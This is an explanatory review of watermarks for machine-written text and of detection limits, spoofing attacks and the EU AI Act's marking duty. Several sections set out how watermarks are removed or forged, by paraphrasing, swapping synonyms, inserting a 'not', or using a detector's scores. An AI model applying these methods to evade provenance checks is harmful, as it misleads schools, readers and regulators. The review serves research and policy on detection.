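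The test for the mark and its guarantee on false positives stay the same. The table shows results for 200-token continuations of news articles. Detection rates are percentages at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark | Qwen3-4B: detected | Qwen3-4B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: detected | Llama-2-7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.92 | – | 6.55 |
| *In the sampler* | | | | |
| Green list, weaker | 96.4 | 5.51 | 88.6 | 7.09 |
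| Green list, stronger | 99.8 | 6.65 | 99.6 | 8.14 |
| Gumbel sampling | 98.0 | 4.89 | 98.8 | 6.56 |
| SynthID-Text | 98.6 | 5.05 | 99.4 | 6.73 |
| *In the weights* | | | | |
| Imitated green list | 76.2 | 5.54 | 58.2 | 7.04 |
| GaussMark | 78.8 | 5.16 | 71.2 | 6.78 |
| MarkTune | 96.4 | 5.04 | 98.2 | 6.75 |

MarkTune came close to SynthID-Text on both measures, and its text was detected far more often than text with the other two marks built into the weights. For answers of the same length to ELI5 questions, detection rates were 94% and 93% with MarkTune, compared with 73% and 62% with GaussMark. Both models are small, and larger ones tend to be harder to watermark.

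Zhao and colleagues warn that fluency measures such as perplexity do not reliably predict how well a marked model performs tasks, so they also ran three benchmarks. None of the three marks in the weights noticeably reduced scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On school mathematics and writing short programs, MarkTune ranked first or second among the three and clearly beat GaussMark, especially on programming. GaussMark probably scored lower because it needs larger random changes to the weights to produce a usable signal.

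Knowledge tests are weak evidence here because researchers usually score them by comparing the probabilities of a few fixed answers. The model writes nothing, so the small errors that a watermark can cause in a long answer cannot build up. The results for mathematics and code are more informative, but a watermark that ranks high among three could still make the model perform worse than it does unmarked.

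The marks also respond differently to editing. After a light paraphrase by another model, the test still detected 84–85% of MarkTune's texts, compared with 70–75% for Gumbel sampling and 55–58% for SynthID-Text. But when the researchers replaced a fifth of the words with synonyms, MarkTune's detection rate fell to 55–58%, while Gumbel sampling's stayed above 92%. A heavier paraphrase reduced MarkTune's detection rate to about 26%.

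### What later changes do to the mark

People usually modify open models. They quantise them, storing the weights less precisely to save memory, and prune them by setting some weights to zero. They also fine-tune models on new data and merge related ones by combining their weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models.

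Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well marks in Llama-2-7B survive such changes. The table gives the percentage of 200-token texts that the detector flagged. The false-positive rate was 5%, so a result near 5% means the mark is gone.

| Change after release | Imitated green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98 | 97 |
| Pruning half of the weights | 100 | 97 |
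| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 50 | 68 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, short | 75 | 69 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, longer | 55 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning on general text, short | 35 | 48 |
| Fine-tuning on general text, longer | 22 | 29 |

Each figure comes from only 100 texts and could be off by up to ten points, but the pattern is clear. Good quantisation and pruning methods are designed to keep the model's output the same, so they also preserve the mark. Fine-tuning on unmarked text trains the model to write without it.

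How much the mark fades depends on the subject. The table covers only news-like texts, in which the mark faded more slowly when the fine-tuning used mathematics. It faded much more in the same models' mathematical answers. A company that fine-tunes a model for legal work may therefore weaken the mark most in the model's legal text.

More training on marked text helps the mark survive fine-tuning. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the model received the usual 40 million tokens of imitation training and then longer fine-tuning on mathematics. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate then found the mark in 48% of its texts. With 9 billion tokens of training, the rate was 81%, or 91% if the model had trained only on marked text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on general text still reduced detection to about 60%, and training on this scale would be expensive for a large model.

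Scharff and colleagues trained a mark to survive merging. At every training step, they temporarily merge the student with the unmarked original and adjust the student so that the merged model keeps the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51, without making the mark stronger before merging. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on German or mathematics still reduced detection of ordinary imitation marks from about 98% to 15–25% in the new specialty and 28–40% elsewhere.

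In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) change only the last layer, which produces the logits, so that it favours one of a fixed set of green lists according to the meaning of the preceding text. After they fine-tuned a marked Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, the detector still caught every news-like text at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 70% of answers to instructions. GaussMark caught 78% of the news-like texts and 30% of the answers. The results for answers matter more because they are closer to what most people use such a model for.

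Watermarks are even harder to detect in short texts. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested OpenStamp on 64-token passages, about 48 words each. The detection rate stayed between 86% and 95% after quantisation or pruning, but light fine-tuning reduced it to 29% for Llama-2-7B and 12% for Mistral-7B. MarkTune's detection rate also declines with fine-tuning, though it starts higher than GaussMark's and falls no faster.

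A mark in the weights is therefore most useful for detecting text from the original model or a compressed copy. It is much less reliable for text from the fine-tuned versions that many companies use, even if nobody has tried to remove the mark.

### Whether developers have reason to mark their models

A developer could use such a mark to see where its model's text ends up, to answer requests from schools and newspapers, or to recognise copying. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) proposes a watermark that would identify text from stolen weights and carry over to smaller models trained to imitate the marked one. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that a student model trained to match a MarkTune teacher kept most of the mark. But recognising copying matters most to companies that keep their weights private. A developer that lets everyone copy its model has less to gain, unless its licence restricts what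 people may do with the copies.

OpenStamp puts the burden on the developer, who has to keep the unmarked weights secret. The method therefore cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public, so the marked versions of four popular open models that Bakshi and colleagues released can serve only as demonstrations. The developer also has to run a detection service that puts every submitted text through the model. OpenStamp's test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because typical scores for unmarked text vary with its source. If the key leaks, the developer cannot replace it in copies that people have already downloaded.

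A positive result may also bring the developer unwelcome attention. Anyone can use a marked open model to write propaganda, and the test would connect the text to the developer's model without identifying the person who wrote it. Users who dislike watermarks can download a competitor's model instead. OpenAI worried about losing ChatGPT users for the same reason, but people who run their own models can switch even more easily.

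No major open-weight release in 2026 is known to have a mark in its weights, though a developer could add one without announcing it. Developers' published work has focused on marking text during sampling instead. On 2 December 2026, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* introduced a form of Gumbel sampling that picks a hidden set of keys at random for each request, so repeated prompts get varied answers. The company reports that it detects 91–95% of marked 256-token answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Mistral can use this method on text it serves itself, but not on text that other people generate from its published weights with their own samplers. Google's free version of SynthID-Text has the same limitation, and so do China's labelling rules when somebody runs a model privately and leaves the label out.

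No later rule or technical advance can add a watermark to the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so they could keep using those copies even if every developer started marking its weights. One such model, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

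## The proof that no watermark survives every rewriter

People who use Gemini or Claude, unlike those who run an unmarked open-weight model, have a watermark to remove. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a determined user can always remove it. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, someone without the key can turn a marked text into an unmarked one that is just as good.

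### What the theorem rules out

The theorem is about strong watermarks. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to one word in ten. At the very least, it has to survive copying and pasting.

Zhang and colleagues judge the quality of a rewrite by how well it answers the user's request. If a student asks for an essay on the French Revolution, a rewrite is as good as the original if it would get the same grade, even if it makes different points from the original. Removing a watermark by this standard is easier than paraphrasing, which has to keep the meaning.

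The first assumption is that the person can tell whether a new version answers the request as well as the old one. Zhang and colleagues think this is realistic because checking work is usually no harder than producing it, so a model that can write a good essay should be able to grade one. The second assumption is that a small random change has a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

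Suppose a text has been rewritten so much that its final form no longer depends on the original. The key influenced only the original, so the final text is as unrelated to the key as an essay written by a person. A test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag it 1% of the time. The provider could catch more of these texts only by flagging more good answers of every kind, including those that people write themselves.

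The simpler version of the theorem guarantees the rewriter's success only when the original answer is of at least median quality, so the guaranteed success rate is about half. A fuller version raises that rate to nearly 99% for a test with 1% false positives. The proof doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so it covers green lists, Gumbel sampling, SynthID-Text and textGrain.

Some requests, such as solving equations that have one solution and giving it in a prescribed format, leave no room for variation. The second assumption fails for these requests, but the provider can't watermark the answers either, because watermarking depends on the same variation.

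*CLUE-MARK* (2024), a paper on image watermarks, gives a shorter proof of a related limit. No watermark can be undetectable, flag marked images, ignore unmarked ones and also survive every change that preserves quality. If the mark doesn't affect quality, swapping a marked image for an equally good unmarked one counts as such a change, so the detector would have to treat the two alike. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' proof, this argument doesn't show that anyone could find a suitable change in a reasonable time.

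### How well the assumptions hold

Zhang and colleagues also tried removing watermarks in practice, using news-like texts written by Llama-2-7B. Their rewriting lowered the average z-score of green-list text from 6.2 to 1.6, well below the usual detection threshold, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred the originals.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the proof's assumptions and got results more favourable to watermarks. They altered watermarked texts by Llama-3.1-70B in up to 1,000 steps, then asked language models which of two originals each altered text had come from. The models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts could still be traced to their originals, which the proof requires to be impossible. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% against human verdicts. The alterations removed the watermark in 26%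 of cases, and in about 10% once people had rejected the texts that had got worse.

These results weaken the proof's guarantee more than its conclusion that no watermark survives every rewriter. A text can keep enough of the original's subject and outline for a model to recognise it, yet lose the word choices that the detector counts. The 10% figure is better evidence for watermarks, but it depends on the automated judges of 2025, and a student can judge the new version without one by reading it.

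Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had more success with repeated machine paraphrasing, which cut detection of a green list from 99.3% to 9.7% in passages of about 300 tokens. Human raters judged that 70% of one paraphrasing model's rewrites preserved the content well. Another model introduced factual errors in one of the paper's printed examples. The original text, a report on Ireland's under-19 women's football team, mentions wins over Bulgaria and Greece. By the third rewrite, the team is Northern Ireland's and has beaten Spain and Scotland. The text still reads well, so someone who didn't know the facts could easily miss the errors.

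Quality is harder to judge in computer code. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that the first assumption fails there, because checking that a program does exactly what a prompt describes is closely related to the halting problem, which no general method can solve. This is a fair objection to the theorem as stated, but in practice many programmers accept code that passes their tests, and code carries only a weak watermark to begin with.

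The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that one can be undetectable, under a cryptographic assumption, and still survive edits to a fixed share of the text. That share is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the entropy per token. Halving the entropy reduces the share by a factor of about 128, so the guarantee is of little use for predictable text.

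### An earlier limit on detectors

Sadasivan and colleagues had already published a different limit, which applies to any detector. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine-written and human-written text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

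At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates, with detection capped at 100%, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible detector scores 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false-positive rate, it catches at most 21% of machine-written texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to fall as models learned to write more like people. Their evidence came from an artificial language and from the small GPT-2 models, and they had to reduce the vocabulary to five groups of tokens to estimate TV.

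Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a tester often has more than one sample. A social media account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. Even if single posts by people and machines are hard to tell apart, small differences add up. By their proof, the best detector reaches an AUROC of A with

n = (1/TV²) × ln(2/(1 − A))

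independent samples. With TV at 0.2 for a single post, 133 posts are enough for an AUROC of 0.99. With TV at 0.1, it takes about 530. Detection fails completely only if the two distributions are identical.

Both results are correct. They don't conflict, because the first limits what a tester can learn from one text of a given length, while the second lets the amount of text grow. Sadasivan and colleagues object that the sentences of an essay are not independent and that a teacher can't ask a student for many more essays. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their own proof to sentences that are not independent, but detection then requires more of them. Their detector also requires the exact distributions of human and machine text, which no real detector has.

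### What changes when the tester has a key

The AUROC limit hardly restricts a keyed watermark in text that nobody has altered. A person writing without the key is very unlikely to match its pattern over a long passage, so for a tester with the key, marked and human texts barely overlap. TV is then close to 1 and so is the limit, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge. They add that no efficient detector could exploit this difference without knowing the secret behind the random numbers, which a watermark tester knows but a classifier does not.

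The limit becomes relevant again if a model without a watermark rewrites the text. The limit then depends on how much the model's rewrites differ from those people would write. If the difference is small, a detector must either miss many of the model's rewrites or wrongly flag many human ones.

The argument of Chakraborty and colleagues does carry over to keyed watermarks, since a watermark widens the gap between human and machine text and so reduces the amount a tester needs. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, work this out for the green list. If rewriting leaves green tokens more common than chance by a fraction ε, the expected length needed to reach a z-score of z is

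T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

where γ is again the share of the vocabulary on the green list. With γ at 0.25 and a threshold of 4, a rewrite that is 30% green instead of 25% needs 1,200 tokens. One that is 27.5% green needs 4,800.

The same researchers asked 14 graduate students to remove a green-list mark by hand while keeping the meaning and length, with prizes for the best. On average, the detector still found the mark after about 800 tokens, or 600 words, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The writers had kept names, long words and phrases from the original, which carried some of the mark. This is the best evidence that a watermark can survive deliberate rewriting, but most school essays are not much longer than 600 words. Chatbots can also do the rewriting now, and in Meta's tests a machine paraphrase removed almost every watermark.

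Extra length helps detection only if some trace of the watermark remains. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues concerns text with no trace, where ε is zero and no length is enough.

### Who would bother

Neither limit applies when someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a document without changing it. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can be useful against people who make little effort, can make cheating or misinformation harder, and can help keep a model's output out of training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that most machine-written text used to be undetectable by default, whereas people have to do something to hide watermarked text.

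The theorem is most relevant when the watermarked model is much better than any unmarked one. It assumes an attacker who makes the changes with a weaker model, which surprised people who thought rewriting required an equally good writer. As Harel-Canada and colleagues note, someone with an equally strong unmarked model can ignore the marked text and ask for a fresh answer. Open-weight models are now good enough for most essays, so a student who wants to avoid detection has little need to remove a watermark. The proof matters more for work that only the best closed models can do, but that work is often code or calculation, where the watermark is weak anyway.

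Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues against watermarks on practical grounds, without relying on the theorem. Even a fairly weak model that adds no watermark can reword a text. He expects EU rules to lead to a free public checker, which would let people revise a text until it tested negative. The rules also call for methods that work across companies, which he thinks would force providers to publish techniques that depend on secrecy.

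The last point is the weakest, because Google published SynthID-Text in full and someone who has read the paper still can't compute the scores without the key. He is right that rewording is easy and that an unlimited checker would help people evade detection. That is one reason providers have kept their checkers closed, which is a serious drawback for everyone who might use them honestly.

The best reply is that an easily removed mark can still identify text from people who don't try to remove it. Removal takes little work, but the person has to know about the mark, find another model and check the new version for factual errors, such as a football team placed in the wrong country. None of these papers measures how many users would do this, although the usefulness of watermarking depends on it. The number may well grow, given the interest in the tool that supposedly removed Claude's watermark.

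### Words the provider never wrote

Making the mark harder to remove creates a different risk. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) describes "piggyback spoofing", in which someone adds a little false or offensive material to a marked text. The more editing the mark can survive, the more they can add before it disappears. The test then wrongly attributes the added material to the provider's model.

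Inserting a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while barely weakening the evidence of a watermark. Suppose a 200-token passage has 160 green tokens, for a z-score of 8.5, and contains "this drug is safe for children". If someone inserts "not" before "safe" and the hash uses one preceding token, the change affects the colours of at most two tokens, and the score falls to 8.3 at worst.

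The detector counts words, but the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. A faithful paraphrase may replace half the words, while an edit that reverses the meaning replaces only one. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) observes that a good watermark would have to survive the paraphrase and vanish after the reversal, which are nearly opposite requirements. Checking the meaning also requires the whole text, but a model writes one token at a time.

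Weakening the mark doesn't solve this. OpenAI's textGrain rarely survives heavy synonym replacement, but inserting a single "not" would barely weaken it. Any mark that survives fixing a typo will probably survive an added "not" too.

*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) points out that in this attack the original model still has to write most of the text, which limits what a forger can produce. It also notes that there is no clear line between a forged text and an edited one. It considers a different attack more practical, in which the forger learns the pattern from many marked samples and then writes new text that matches it. Longer hashes and a closed detector make that second attack harder, but they don't prevent small edits to genuine output.

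An ordinary digital signature would stop this forgery because any change to the text invalidates it, but even correcting a comma would invalidate it. Several designs therefore offer a compromise. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) hides a hash of the prompt or of earlier text in the watermark. After a small edit, the tester can still read the hash, but it no longer matches, which helps to locate the change. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* combines a watermark that survives edits with one that doesn't. If only the first remains, the tester knows that the text came from the model and that someone has altered it. With either method, a person must still read the text to tell whether an edit corrected a spelling or reversed a claim.

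*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes a detector that recovers the model's original passage, which gives that person something to compare it with. The detector accepts a text only if it is close to something the model wrote. A reader could then see that the model had called the drug safe, and a teacher could see how much of an essay a student had changed. One version lets anyone test a text with a public key. But the work is a mathematical construction, and its guarantee that the mark survives covers only substituted words, while real editing nearly always involves adding and deleting words too.

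## The European Union's duty to mark machine-written text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required AI providers to mark the text their systems write. The duty applies even if the mark is easy to remove. It is the reason Claude and ChatGPT now have text watermarks.

### Who must mark what

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

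The feasibility clause limits how well the mark has to work, but the duty to mark is in the sentence before that clause and has no such condition. A provider could therefore argue that no text watermark survives a paraphrase by another model, but it could hardly argue that this excuses it from using one.

The duty applies to AI systems, such as chatbots and writing tools, not to the models inside them, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026). A small company that builds a travel assistant on OpenAI's API is therefore a provider itself. OpenAI leaves its watermark off by default in the API, so the small company has to switch it on or find another way to comply.

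The article makes an exception where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input. Puccetti, who finished the Commission's study in January 2026, noted that nothing defined an assistive function. The Commission published guidelines on 20 July that give grammar checks, spelling checks and format conversion as examples. Many cases are still unclear, such as a request to make a draft shorter and livelier. A system that makes only light corrections leaves little of the watermark in the text, so in practice watermarking partly matches the exception.

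According to Paul Weiss, the guidelines also exclude source code, messages between machines and short outputs such as single words and image captions. The exclusion of code matters for the dispute over quality because researchers have measured some of the clearest harm from watermarks in programs. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless watermark the output of their programming tools, which also write explanations in prose. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the law, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

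Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish machine-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that meets both conditions can leave out the label, but the provider of its AI system must still mark the text.

### The two deadlines

Providers of systems that came onto the EU market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply with the marking duty from the start. Providers of older systems had until 2 December, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, created this delay, which applied only to the providers' marking duty. Nobody has to mark text that was already available before August.

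The December deadline has passed. Anthropic had marked its older models by early December. OpenAI's October launch met the deadline if ChatGPT counts as a system already on the market. Outsiders cannot tell how fully OpenAI complies, because it has not explained which EU users are eligible for the mark.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. It is too early to tell how strictly the authorities will judge a weak text watermark.

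### Five methods and five requirements

Puccetti compared five ways to meet the duty for text: watermarking, structural marking (a mark in the model's weights), metadata, logging (a record of what the model wrote) and detection with style classifiers.

The study assessed these methods against five requirements:

- **Effectiveness:** how well the method distinguishes machine-written from human text.
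- **Robustness:** how well it withstands editing.
- **Reliability:** how consistently it works across different uses, and how hard it is to forge.
- **Accessibility:** how easily people can run a check and understand the result.
- **Interoperability:** whether one detection approach can work for every provider.

Accessibility comes from another paragraph of Article 50, and the other four are in Article 50(2) itself.

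Puccetti found that the methods come close to meeting each requirement individually, but no single method meets all five. Robustness conflicts most with reliability, because the marks that best survive editing are the easiest to misuse for forgery. Adding signed metadata to a watermark does not solve the problem, because a forger can delete the signature and then edit the watermarked text. No method can achieve interoperability unless providers and regulators agree on how to do it.

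Puccetti concludes that the methods do not significantly lower quality. This is fair for distortion-free watermarks when people read one answer at a time, and for metadata and logging, which do not change the wording. It is too favourable to green lists, which can damage code.

Puccetti suggests different methods for different uses. General chatbots could combine watermarks with metadata, while a customer-service assistant could use a watermark, perhaps with a classifier. Puccetti suggests metadata for sensitive material such as medical documents, which seems sensible because some watermarks introduced errors into models' medical answers. Developers of open-weight models could use structural marking, though fine-tuning tends to weaken it.

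### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act does not specify which methods providers should use. The Commission had independent experts write a voluntary guide, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 10 June. A provider that signs it must accept all the commitments for providers, though some measures under them are optional.

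The rules for text depend on whether it is in a file. "Containerised" text, such as a PDF or a Word document, needs both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. "Free-form" text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark.

| Method | Status for text in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mandatory above 200 tokens |
| Metadata | Mandatory where the file format supports it |
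| Structural marking | No specific duty, only encouragement to watermark at the model level |
| Logging | Optional, and insufficient alone |
| Style classifiers | Optional |

Bontcheva and colleagues set the limit at 200 tokens because they judged that current methods often cannot mark shorter text with even basic reliability. They expect the limit to fall as methods improve. For now, the limit exempts many emails, product reviews and social media posts, including fake ones.

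However, text length only roughly predicts whether a watermark can be detected, because detection also depends on the kind of text. A provider may have to mark a 250-token calculation even though its own detector will usually fail to identify it.

Signatories to the Code have to demonstrate low error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, but the Code sets no maximum rate. They can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the documentation.

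The robustness requirements look much stricter. The Code lists word substitution, paraphrasing, and translating the text into another language and back among the "typical processing operations" that marks should withstand. Current text watermarks fall well short, as OpenAI's and Meta's own tests showed. Signatories will have to rely on the qualification that robustness is required only "to the extent technically feasible". For files, they can also rely on the metadata, because under the Code all the layers are assessed together, but a chatbot's reply has no second layer.

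Logging could fill some of that gap. It doesn't change the wording, and it can identify a calculation that is too short for a watermark. The first draft of the Code required logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), but the final version made it optional. A provider that keeps logs must limit them to the output and let users control what it records and for how long. This protects privacy, but it probably also lets people who plan to hide their use of AI opt out.

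Logs may be more useful inside an institution. Puccetti expects schools to make more use of self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read. Tutors could then see what a student did with the school's system, but not whether the student used a different chatbot at home.

Bontcheva and colleagues left style classifiers optional because they did not consider them mature enough. That seems harsh for unaltered text, on which the best commercial classifiers do well. It makes more sense for content that has lost its mark, which is the case the Code covers, because someone who rewords a text to remove a watermark may also fool a classifier.

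### Open-weight models and missing signatures

The Code's first draft was stricter on open-weight developers. The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the draft suggested they build marks into the weights during training. The final Code only encourages developers who sign it to watermark at the model level and to make marking easy for companies that build on their models.

This change avoids committing developers to a technique that often fails after fine-tuning, but it leaves a large gap because people who run open-weight models privately can still leave the mark out. A company that offers the public a chatbot based on such a model has the same marking duty as OpenAI.

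According to the European Commission (2026), 95 organisations had signed the provider section of the Code by September 2026. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the Code covers the companies behind the best-known chatbots. xAI, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. The absence of DeepSeek and Alibaba matters because both publish open-weight models that other companies use.

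Companies that did not sign the Code of Practice must still comply fully with Article 50. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that they have to show by other means that their measures are adequate. They may have to compare those measures with the Code's, and they can expect more requests for information. Signatories can rely on the Code throughout the EU, because the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have approved it for demonstrating compliance. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, so authorities can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

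### Who can run the test

Article 50(2) requires output to be "detectable" but does not say who must be able to detect it. Under the Code, providers have to make a detector available. Paul Weiss thinks this goes beyond the article's express marking duty, while the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says the Code adds no obligations. The Commission's reading makes better sense of the word "detectable", because a mark that only its maker can find does little to help the public recognise machine-written text.

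The Code makes an exception for free-form text. Because watermarks in such text are less reliable, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. Providers must give these experts free access, and the restriction is supposed to last only until better methods are available. Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed detectors appear to use this exception.

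A school can therefore apply for access, but a student it accuses may not qualify. Another rule entitles users of a detector to a digitally signed record of the result, including a timestamp and a hash of the text. The student could use this record to check that the school had tested the right version.

The Code also requires a provider that replaces its detector to ensure that the new one still recognises text the provider marked earlier. A provider that shuts down its detector without a replacement, for instance because it is going out of business, must hand the detector over to the authorities. Without such rules, a watermark could become useless even if the text had not changed.

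Someone who does not know which model wrote a text would have to try each provider's detector. Puccetti proposes a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that providers could choose to join. It would first check for authentic metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating provider's detector. In a less demanding version, trusted third parties would run several such services.

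Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. The Code lets them choose from four options:

- a standard interface that sends queries to the relevant detectors
- a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a joint detector run by a group of signatories
- another solution that works comparably well.

A service that consults many detectors will produce more false alarms. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, 9.6% of human texts will be flagged by at least one detector. To bring the combined rate down to 1%, each detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A test that catches 80% of marked 200-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate would need about 310 tokens to catch the same share at 0.1%. A signpost avoids the problem because only one detector has to run,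 but in plain text the signpost might have to compete with the watermark for the same open word choices.

### What a public detector would change

Providers worry that people would use a public detector to remove or forge watermarks. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), from Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much a public detector would help such attackers. They used a false-positive rate of 0.1% and answers by Qwen2.5-7B that averaged 360 tokens. In the forgery tests, an attacker tried to make human-written text test positive. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded against watermarks with a single key.

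| Attack | Watermark | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector that scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewriting | Gumbel sampling | 70.4 | 81.4 | 99.9 |
| Removal by rewriting | Green list | 90.1 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | Gumbel sampling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 72.2 |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | Green list | 8.6 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Forgery by rewriting | Gumbel sampling | 0.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
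| Forgery by rewriting | Green list | 0.4 | 1.1 | 78.6 |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | Gumbel sampling | 0.2 | 0.3 | 56.3 |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | Green list | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

A yes-or-no detector made removing the watermark somewhat easier, mostly by showing attackers when they could stop, but it hardly helped them forge one. Detailed scores were much more dangerous, and the researchers found that a single numerical score for the whole text was about as risky as a score for every token.

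These results weaken the case for keeping yes-or-no detectors secret. Li, who helped design OpenAI's textGrain, is right that people could keep rewording a text until it passed, but in these tests most rewrites removed the mark without the use of a detector. The experiment assumed that someone was already trying to remove the mark, so it did not measure whether an easy public check would encourage more people to try.

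Milis and colleagues also propose using the two keys in Meta's TextSeal to publish a more informative detector while limiting the harm from misuse. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret. Someone who uses the public detector to guide their edits changes the score for the public key much more than the score for the secret one.

The provider can test for this difference. Suppose a forger takes a 300-token human text, which would score about 300 under each key by chance, and raises its public score to 450. If the private score stays at 300, the gap is 150. For unaltered, unmarked text, the gap averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 24.5, or √(2 × 300). A gap of 150 is about six standard deviations above the average, far too large to be chance. In unaltered marked text, the two scores should rise by about the same amount.

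In the team's experiments, the strongest forgery attack worked on almost every text without this check. The check caught most but not all of the forgeries, and the researchers do not claim that the method makes forgery impossible. Seeing the public half of the watermark helped people remove the mark only when they changed few words. Those willing to rewrite the whole text did better without the detector, because ordinary rewriting removes the mark with less loss of quality.

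The public test is also weaker than the provider's own, because each key influences only half of the tokens. To reach the same certainty, it needs about twice as much text as a test that uses both keys. A forged text could still pass the public test, and the person wrongly accused of using AI, or the provider blamed for the text, would then depend on the provider's private check to correct the mistake. Even so, split keys would let schools and online platforms run a first check themselves, which they can't do with the watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT.

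### China and California

Chinese and Californian law do not require an invisible mark in plain text. China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text mainly through visible notices. A service must put a notice in the text or next to it on the screen, and must add a hidden label to the metadata of files. The rules only encourage watermarks. Users can ask for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. If someone copies the words without the notice, a reader has no mark to test for unless the provider chose to add a watermark.

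California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool that detects them. Milis and colleagues cite it as an example of the growing number of rules that require watermarks, but it does not cover text.
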